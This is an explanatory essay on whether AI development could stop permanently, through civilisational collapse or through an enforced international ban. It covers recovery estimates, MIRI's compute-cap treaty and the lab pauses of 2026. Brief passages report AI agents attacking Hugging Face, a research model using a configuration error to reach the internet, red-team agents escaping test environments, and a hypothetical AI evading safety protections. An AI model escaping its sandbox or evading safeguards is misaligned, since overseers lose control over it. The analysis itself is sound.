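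| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1–2x |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3x |
| Institutions and values, including the scientific method | 5–10x |
| Possible aversion to technology | 0.9–1x |

These factors multiply to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster. Her best guess is that industry would return after 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without that factor, her best guess would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her starting figures also measure the time to reach an industrial revolution, which in Britain came about 260 years before today's AI. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* criticizes writers on this subject for rarely defining "recovery". The definition matters a lot here, because a society with steam engines has recovered by some standards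 but can't make a computer chip.

These figures all describe a delay, which Rodriguez expects to become permanent only if a natural disaster kills everyone before civilization recovers. The long survival of the genus *Homo* implies a yearly chance of natural extinction below 1 in 870,000, which puts the chance of recovering in time between 97% and 99.99%. If she used a much more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000, based on our own species alone, the chance of recovery in her pessimistic case would fall to between 32% and 93%.

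Less complete collapses should be easier to recover from. Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on MacAskill's chapter, points out that a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but with modern tools and books. It estimates that recovery would take perhaps centuries. In a comment on the video, Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, summarised his conclusion that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, but that nobody can rule them out.

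### Coal and climate

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools. People have since burned much of the easiest supply, but enough remains for at least one more attempt at industrialising. The North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double Britain's output in 1850. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, the world's surface coal held about 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010, slightly more than people got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980.

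If people burned the remaining accessible fossil fuels before a collapse, survivors would find it much harder to rebuild industry. MacAskill (2022) noted that the science writer Lewis Dartnell concluded that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult. Charcoal can replace coal in furnaces, and rivers can drive generators, but both tie industry to places with plenty of forest or falling water.

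Rodriguez became more pessimistic after writing her draft, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This weakens the argument from farming's many origins, because they all depended on the same stable climate.

MacAskill worries less about this. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes and criticises a passage in which he argues that temperate regions would emerge "relatively unscathed". He adds in his notes that even 15 degrees of warming would not take North America, Europe or China past the temperatures that kill the major crops. But crops can survive and still yield too little to feed people who don't farm, and a chip industry needs many such people.

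### Can people forget how to build something?

Books record only part of what people know. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle or tell by feel that a machine is about to fail. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections to argue that building the weapons depends on such skill. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important, though qualified, sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

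Britain took more than five years to get from its decision to build an atomic bomb, in January 1947, to its first test, even though British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war. The whole American project had taken about three years. Britain had less money, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A better example is a material code-named Fogbank, which the United States made for warheads until the late 1980s and needed again in about 2000. By then it had few records of the process, and most of the staff who knew the process had left. It did not manage to make Fogbank again until 2008. Engineers at Los Alamos later explained that an impurity in one of the original ingredients had been essential, and that nobody had known this the first time.

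Fogbank also shows that a lost technology can be recovered, since people made it again after about eight years. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years, although they didn't have to build it. In a society with working industry, losing tacit knowledge seems to delay a technology by years rather than centuries.

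*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that to make disarmament hard to reverse, a country would have to dismantle the whole system of materials, skills and institutions behind its weapons and let tacit knowledge fade. A collapse would do much of that to AI without anyone intending it. Common Dreams objects to the idea of disinvention, arguing that people abandon technologies rather than disinvent them, as they did the penny-farthing. But cyclists gave up the penny-farthing for a better bicycle. AI would stay abandoned only as long as people had no use for it or no means of building it.

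### Skills that societies have lost before

People do not lose their skills just because buildings are destroyed. Hiroshima, which could draw on help from the rest of Japan, regained its earlier population about ten years after the atomic bomb. Skills are more likely to disappear when the society that taught and paid for them breaks up.

| What people stopped doing | When it returned | Why it could return |
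|---|---|---|
| Writing, in Greece after about 1200 BC | About 400 years later | Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet |
| Making pots on a wheel, in Britain after Roman rule | Almost 300 years later | Potters in mainland Europe still used wheels |
| Building in concrete on the Roman scale, in western Europe | More than 1,000 years later | Engineers developed new cements |

At the end of the Bronze Age, the Mycenaean and Hittite states fell, while Egypt and Assyria were weakened but survived. Greece lost writing and regained it because some of its neighbours had kept it. The surviving clay tablets did not help, because the old Greek script stayed unreadable until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

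Rodriguez finds the loss of concrete especially troubling because, on her account, people mostly couldn't build with it again until 1824, even though the Pantheon still stood in Rome as a model. Her account is probably too bleak. Builders kept using lime mortar, and copies of a Roman architect's book that included a recipe survived. For centuries hardly anyone could afford to build on the Pantheon's scale, so the skill would have been rare even if everyone had read the book.

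Tasmania is the most disputed case. Rising seas cut it off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually stopped making bone tools and eating fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich blames their small numbers. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person and most do worse, but a few do better by luck or effort. The average skill then changes each generation by

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

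where N is the number of learners, α is how far copies typically fall short, and β is how much learners vary. Skill declines if N is too small. If α is 7 times β, about 600 learners are enough to sustain the skill. If α is 10 times β, it takes about 12,000, so harder skills need many more people.

Dwight Read, another anthropologist, replied that Tasmania's simple tools suited conditions there. Its people may have given up fish because other food was more worth the effort, rather than because they forgot how to catch it. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally that the evidence doesn't support population size as the explanation for such changes. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that Pacific islands with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Larger populations may sustain more complex tools, but Tasmania is weak evidence that they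 do. It also can't show how long recovery from a collapse takes, because no collapse had happened there and its people may not have wanted the old tools.

In the Greek and British cases, people could relearn a skill from neighbours who still had it. A worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours unless some regions escaped the worst damage, as Rodriguez thinks some would.

### What papers, weights and chips would preserve

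Chip factories depend heavily on tacit knowledge. For decades Intel had a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new factory reproduced a successful one down to small details, because engineers couldn't always tell which details mattered. Survivors who had every published paper on lithography would still have to work out those details again.

Old machines, even broken ones, would help survivors rebuild. Rodriguez gives the example of the precision screw, which took craftsmen 200 to 300 years to perfect. A survivor who finds one can use it to cut many more. Lithography machines are much harder to learn from, because making their parts requires other advanced machines.

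Books in dry places can last for centuries, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare. But researchers publish their work on AI mostly online, and hard drives often fail within about ten years, while magnetic tape may last about thirty. In 2020 the software company GitHub put 21 terabytes of public computer code on film designed to last up to 1,000 years, and stored it in an Arctic mine. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about two-thirds of a terabyte, so the same amount of film could hold around 30 models of that size. But somebody would have to make the copies before the collapse, and survivors would need working computers to use them.

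Survivors might still have some working AI for the first few decades after a collapse. A server with eight large chips can run V3 on about 10 kilowatts. Rodriguez describes a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 5.7 kilowatts, which is enough to run the server more than half the time. Supplying Project Rainier, Anthropic's site in Indiana, would take about 130,000 such windmills, so survivors could use an old model long before they could train a new one at today's scale. The old model could teach them chemistry or help them repair a generator, although a model trained mainly on text would lack much of the tacit knowledge that is also missing from books.

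This advantage would last only as long as the hardware, and most chips in constant use would probably fail within twenty years. Sealed spares would probably last longer, but nobody has tested modern AI chips over several decades of storage, and other parts of the server might fail first. Once the hardware failed, stored weights would be useless until someone made chips again.

Getting from early computers to modern AI would be quicker the second time. More than seventy years passed between ENIAC and the invention of the transformer in 2017. A rebuilt society that still had the transformer paper could start training models as soon as it had suitable chips. It wouldn't need EUV machines, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips that TSMC made without them. Learning to train models also seems fairly quick, given that DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and released V3 the following year. Survivors' descendants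 would have to train their own engineers, however, whereas DeepSeek could hire experienced ones.

The slow part of redeveloping AI would be rebuilding what chipmaking depends on, including mines, chemical plants, machine tools and markets large enough to justify a chip factory.

### Stagnation and repeated collapse

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which implies that AI would return after a collapse. The conjecture is that if efforts to develop science and technology do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Autonomous AI would surely count as important, so if it is possible, somebody would build it sooner or later.

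The conjecture is plausible because useful technologies reward whoever develops them, and over thousands of years many different societies would get the chance. But it sets no date, and its "if" leaves out the cases that matter most after a collapse. Some capabilities also need enormous spending with little immediate return. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, although several countries could probably manage it if they cared enough. Frontier AI is expensive too, but even modest versions of it are useful, so people would have reasons to take it up again in stages. Survivors might instead reject it for good, but all of them would have to agree, and so would their descendants. (Whether governments could enforce a lasting ban is a separate question.)

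In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom described what could happen if the conjecture's condition failed. Under "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which means coming close to the highest possible productivity and control over nature. He listed three forms, in which civilisation never recovers from a collapse, levels off, or repeatedly recovers and collapses. A civilisation could level off after building autonomous AI, so only some kinds of stagnation would permanently prevent such AI.

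A first collapse would be evidence that civilisations like ours are fragile, so it would raise the estimated chance of another. MacAskill illustrates this in his notes with two theories. Under the first, which he gives a 90% probability, a civilisation at our level has a 1% chance of collapsing within a century. Under the second, which he gives 10%, the chance is 40%. The overall chance is about 5%. A collapse would make the second theory much more likely and raise the chance of another collapse after recovery to about 33%. He adds that more realistic assumptions would give a smaller increase.

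Let r be the chance of recovering from each collapse, and q the chance that a recovered civilisation collapses again before it builds autonomous AI. Then, after a first collapse,

chance of building it eventually = r × (1 − q) / (1 − r × q)

Rodriguez's lowest main estimate of the chance that humanity recovers from a collapse (r) is 97%. If a recovered civilisation has a 33% chance of collapsing again before it develops AI (q), the chance that AI is eventually developed again is 96%. Even if four in five recovered civilisations collapsed again, it would be 87%, because humanity would get many attempts. Bostrom similarly argued that the longer a cycle of collapses continues, the more likely people are to either die out or advance beyond it.

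That argument assumes that recovery is equally likely after each collapse, which *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* questions. Each civilisation uses up more of the accessible coal and ores. If the chance of recovery started at 97% but halved after every collapse, and four in five civilisations still collapsed again, the chance of ever building autonomous AI would drop from 87% to about 29%. Nobody knows how fast the chance of recovery would actually fall. Scrap metal and surviving books would slow the decline, but burned coal can't be replaced on any useful timescale. A series of collapses might therefore end AI permanently, though a single one is unlikely to.

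### Would a second attempt go better?

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of what it could have become. People who agree and think advanced AI is necessary to cure most diseases or settle other planets regard never building it as an enormous loss. Others think a good future doesn't require AI, or that nobody is wronged if a vast future population never exists.

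Bostrom's view makes a delay much easier to accept. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that standard, a 33,000-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the existential risk from the second attempt by even 0.004 percentage points.

The harm from a collapse would far outweigh the benefit of delaying AI. If there were a 3% chance of never recovering, the second attempt at AI might have to be up to three percentage points safer to make up for that risk, before counting the billions of people who might die. A pause in AI development would be a much better way to gain time to prepare.

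Survivors might still be better prepared. They would know that advanced AI was possible, and they might have records of past failures, such as this summer's attack on Hugging Face. If AI had caused the collapse, they would have a strong motive to be careful.

Belfield thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. The old research would also bring risks as well as benefits. If people had the transformer paper before they had the chips, they could go from their first AI models to very capable ones much faster than we did. They would have less experience of weak models and less time to build institutions to control strong ones. Much of what today's developers know about making models behave safely is also tacit, so survivors would probably have to relearn it from their own models.

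## Could governments or companies stop AI development and keep it stopped?

A collapse would stop AI development by removing the means to continue it. Governments or companies could stop while they still had the means, but they would have to keep deciding not to resume. No government has banned frontier AI yet. The evidence comes from detailed proposals for a ban, the history of other technologies, and several short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

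### How a ban would work

MIRI campaigns for a halt to AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments stop frontier AI on demand. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium that would use those tools, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could continue without a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher want both, but argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the Off Switch. They admit that a Halt would be difficult to arrange and would delay AI's benefits.

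*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty six months later. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press other states to join. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

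The MIRI treaty would limit the number of operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train it again, though people could still use it. Existing laws set higher thresholds and don't ban models that exceed them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra safety duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a California law does the same for frontier models above 10^26.

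To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would trace sales, watch electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and encourage whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, in one place outside a monitored site. Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant parts on the chips might do some of the checking later.

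The treaty would also ban research towards more capable general models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could interview them and offer protection to those who report violations. States that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then efforts to disrupt their projects. (Whether threats of sabotage could restrain states without a treaty is a separate question.)

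All this would give governments a great deal of power over computing and scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse it, but they think superintelligence would concentrate power even more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people.

### How much cheating would inspectors catch?

The chance of catching a secret training run depends on its size. Suppose an H100 works at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 10^15 operations a second. Then

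chips needed = operations in the run / (10^15 × seconds of training)

Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Doing that many in 90 days would take about 64,000 H100 chips. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, they would draw 80 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

A run of 10^24 operations would take about 130 chips and 160 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. A group that obeyed the 16-chip rule could pass 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Inspectors would therefore probably catch a secret frontier run, but could easily miss one just over the limit.

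A state might also break the treaty openly. Since the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a government that withdrew could start a large training run almost immediately. Scher and colleagues considered requiring everyone to dismantle the chips and factories, which could force a cheating state to spend a decade or more rebuilding them. They decided against it so that people could keep using today's models. This makes countries more willing to sign the treaty, but it also increases the danger if one of them leaves.

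### Why a fixed limit wears out

A small hidden run matters little today because it produces a model far behind the frontier. That changes as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor k is

t = ln(k) / ln(3)

The computation needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls tenfold every 2.1 years. To keep capabilities where they are, the coalition would have to lower the threshold for its ban from 10^24 operations to 10^23 after about two years, and to 10^22 after about four. The ban would then cover every run that the coalition originally allowed with approval. The 16-chip limit would shrink to a single chip in two and a half years. Scher and colleagues conclude that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers, and think it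 would be wrong to try.

The estimates of progress in methods vary so much that the limit could last a long time or hardly any:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Compute needed falls tenfold in | A run of 10^24 operations matches Grok 4 in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 4.9 years | 13 years |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 10x | 1.0 year | 2.7 years |

A limit on compute might itself slow this progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from past methods came from applying them at ever larger scale, and a ban would prevent that. The top row may therefore be closest to what would happen under a treaty.

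But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Another invention like that could make the limit obsolete before diplomats revised it. An approach to AI outside today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

A compute limit therefore has to keep falling unless governments also restrict research, so the treaty limits both compute and research. The research ban is the treaty's weakest part because inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can think about a better method at home and test it on just a few of them. Governments have some experience keeping nuclear research secret, though nuclear physicists never worked in an industry that sold products to most of the world's businesses.

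Limits on training also become less useful once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Anyone with a copy could run it without further training, so governments would have to police the everyday use of chips as well. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early.

### Would the world agree to stop?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider a ban as one of four ways humanity could survive AI. They call it a "cultural plateau", in which people could build extremely powerful AI but collectively forbid the research. (In the other three, the science proves too hard, powerful AI does not have the goal of destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable any system that does.) They want humanity to survive for thousands of years, so a ban would have to last that long. It could cover only systems more advanced than today's, though the line would be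 fuzzy. A more drastic ban would cover all machine learning, or even all artificial computation.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that governments or companies will stop AI development and keep it stopped, first because people don't agree that AI threatens human survival. As evidence, they quote a 2024 interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was no emergency yet, only a line on a graph. By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower development, so this reason is weaker than when they wrote. Governments might also support a halt because they feared mass unemployment or war, even if they didn't believe AI could cause human extinction.

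They also point to the temptation to keep developing AI. It makes money, engineers enjoy improving it, and it becomes harder to give up as people build their work around it. A ban like the one MIRI proposes would reduce this temptation by leaving existing models in use, but companies would still know that a better model would sell.

Their third objection is the race between developers. Each developer would collect most of the rewards of success, while everyone would share the risk. Suppose all other states have stopped, and one is deciding whether to continue in secret. It would gain G if it succeeded and lose L in a disaster, which has probability p. Continuing pays if

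(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the chance of disaster is 10%, cheating on an agreement to stop is worthwhile when the benefit of success is more than a ninth as large as the harm from a disaster. At 50%, the benefit must exceed the harm. If other states are still building AI, stopping removes only part of the danger, which further weakens the case for stopping alone.

Inspections can reassure states that the others have stopped, but they don't change how a leader weighs the benefits of winning the AI race against the risk of disaster. A lasting ban therefore needs both good inspectors and leaders who believe the danger is real. Cappelen and colleagues think public debate could persuade leaders, and compare this with the abolition of chattel slavery. They also mention that AI systems might persuade people to support a ban.

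### Could an accident create the will for a ban?

Cappelen and colleagues discuss accidents more fully than any other route to stopping AI development. A disaster could convince governments of the danger and give them something specific to agree on, such as banning the ability that caused it. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have prevented it with a small change. But larger accidents are less likely to happen.

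This leads Cappelen and colleagues to argue that safety work could do harm by preventing accidents that would have built support for a ban. For example, a safety system might stop an AI from destroying a city in 2030, so nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a stronger AI might evade the same protection and destroy humanity. Preventing the first accident would then have removed the best chance of preventing the second. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident or a near miss into support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They also see a reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents over licensing models in advance, because licences would prevent more accidents.

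The argument depends on accidents leading to bans, and the historical examples that Cappelen and colleagues give are weak. Passenger airships disappeared after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, but aeroplanes were about to replace them anyway. American orders for nuclear reactors had already collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Cappelen and colleagues say nobody has since built an American nuclear plant from scratch, but a utility in Georgia opened two new reactors beside its old ones in 2023 and 2024. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until 2019, and in 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft's data centres. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them.

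The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 met one of their conditions, since AI agents clearly carried it out. But it killed nobody, and OpenAI could treat it as a security fault to repair. The company paused, tightened its controls and resumed. An accident that killed people might have a different effect, but developers would still have strong reasons to look for a repair first.

### How earlier bans and pauses turned out

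Governments and scientists have restrained several technologies, with mixed results.

| What people restricted | What held | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The United States and Britain gave up theirs | The Soviet Union kept a large secret programme |
| Human cloning | Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person | Scientists kept improving the methods |
| Nuclear test explosions | Nearly all testing had stopped by the end of the 1990s | The first pause lasted less than three years |
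| Making bird flu spread more easily | Laboratories kept to a voluntary pause | The work resumed after a year |

The treaty against biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, and in 1973 set up Biopreparat, which developed such weapons under cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

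So thousands of people had worked on forbidden weapons for about sixteen years before outsiders had good evidence of it. A frontier data centre would be easier to spot than a laboratory, but a banned research programme on a few hundred chips might be about as hard to find as Biopreparat. More encouragingly, President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. He did so partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones, however, and few governments see so little use for AI.

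Human cloning became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a cloned sheep. Dozens of countries have banned cloning people, and the bans seem to have held for almost thirty years. They are easier to maintain because cloning is unreliable and hardly anybody needs it to have a child. Scientists have still come closer to being able to clone a person. In 2013 they produced stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 they reported cloning monkeys. If AI researchers likewise kept doing the research that a ban allowed, anyone who broke the ban would need less and less time to build what it prohibited.

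One determined person can also break a scientific taboo. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years, and no rush of imitators followed. Building a single banned AI model would be a more serious violation, because anyone with the file could copy it.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, and two months later set off the most powerful bomb ever detonated. It had plainly prepared during the pause. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, so the superpowers tested underground, more often than before. A 1996 treaty banned all tests. It never formally took effect, but between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested.

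Distant instruments can detect an underground explosion, which helped the later nuclear test ban because states didn't have to trust each other to comply. The main nuclear powers also lost little by stopping, because each had already carried out hundreds of tests and could use computers to maintain its weapons. An AI company that stops large training runs but keeps doing small experiments is in a similar position. Its work continues more slowly, and it learns things that will help if it resumes large runs.

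Bird flu research is the best example of researchers choosing to stop their own work. In 2011 two laboratories made the H5N1 virus spread through the air between ferrets, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and resumed work after several governments had published rules for it. From 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind, and then allowed them again after reviewing each one. Both pauses allowed time to write rules, but neither became a lasting ban.

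### The pauses of 2026

AI companies had talked about pausing for years before security failures led OpenAI to pause some of its work. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for some work in which the models could execute code. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it hardened its systems and expanded monitoring. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later said that its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

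Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but broader. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on October 1, after 11 days. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Three weeks after the restart, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research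 said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

Anthropic's latest delay is different, because Amodei says no incident caused it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he announced on November 30 that the company would not start pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of a training run. The delay is at least six weeks. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other staff. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

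The delay came 11 days after Anthropic listed on the stock market, when new shareholders might have expected the company to hurry. That makes it better evidence of willingness to slow down than a pause to repair a breach. But smaller research runs have continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

All of these pauses were short. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, even a six-week halt to all progress would only leave a model managing tasks of about eight hours instead of ten. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to continue, and none of the pauses required a competitor to stop too.

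### From promises to law

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on September 12. In the essay that prompted the endorsements, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Companies would have trouble agreeing on a pace by themselves because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products.

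The White House accord that followed on September 29 was voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which restricts how much compute a company may use or how capable its models may become.

In his November essay, Amodei argued that voluntary measures were not enough and asked for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, and government agencies or licensed bodies would test the models. A regulator could forbid the release of a model it judged too dangerous. This would amount to a licensing system, but development could continue.

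A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News. Such a limit would not erode as a compute cap does, because it would apply to what a model can do. But regulators would need tests to measure a model's capabilities, and METR already struggles to measure those of today's best models.

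Companies that ask for regulation may also hope to benefit, because a rich company can meet the rules more easily than a new competitor can. The proposals can still be sincere, and OpenAI evidently gave something up by pausing, since it says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The larger obstacle is political. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

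### Washington and Beijing

American law can't stop Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making others do the same, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to share methods for testing models before release. His prepared remarks did not make clear whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks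 to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI remains under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

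The military agreement concerns how armies use AI, so both countries remain free to train any AI they like. It may still be useful practice for a treaty on training, which would need the same people to talk and a working channel for reporting violations. Arms control has often started with modest steps, which is why Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages.

But competition between the two countries intensified in the same week. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. MIRI's plan also includes export controls, mainly against countries that refuse to join. But the plan needs both the United States and China, and American controls give China a reason to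 make its own chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy, because they are developing their own, though he thinks they are many years behind. If they succeed, inspectors would have to track a second supply chain.

### Opposition to data centres

Residents and local governments can also slow AI by lawful means, because data centres need land, water, electricity and planning permission. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of projects that opponents helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. By comparison, the hyperscalers may spend about $1 trillion in 2027 alone.

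Opponents of data centres mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, so a developer can often satisfy them by changing the project or moving it. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power. Developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, and in 2022 Singapore began approving new data centres again if they were efficient. In Ireland, the grid operator effectively closed Dublin to new data centres for several years, and technology companies expanded elsewhere.

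Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new users of electricity, including data centres, in a power emergency. These cuts protect households and interrupt computing for hours at most, so they hardly affect the pace of AI.

A national moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would do more. American companies would have to put new chips in existing buildings or abroad, and the export rules that now apply to China could also limit where the chips went. But existing data centres would keep running, so the moratorium would slow the growth of compute without stopping anyone from training a model.

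### How long could a ban last?

A ban that worked at first would still have to survive changes of government, wars and new inventions. Suppose n countries could each build advanced AI, and each has a chance d of breaking the ban in any year. The chance that the ban survives t years is

(1 − d)^(n × t)

If each of ten countries has a 1% chance per year of successfully breaking the ban, the ban has a 37% chance of lasting ten years and almost no chance of lasting a century. If the coalition caught and stopped nine violators out of ten before they succeeded, each country's annual chance would fall to 0.1%. The ban would then have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 37% chance of lasting a hundred, and less than a one in 10,000 chance of lasting a thousand.

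The risk that a ban fails could change over time. A taboo against developing AI might strengthen, as the one against slavery did, but better methods would make cheating easier. A permanent ban would require the risk to fall almost to zero and stay there, which no ban on a useful technology has achieved. This supports Chalmers's doubt that anyone could prevent AI indefinitely.

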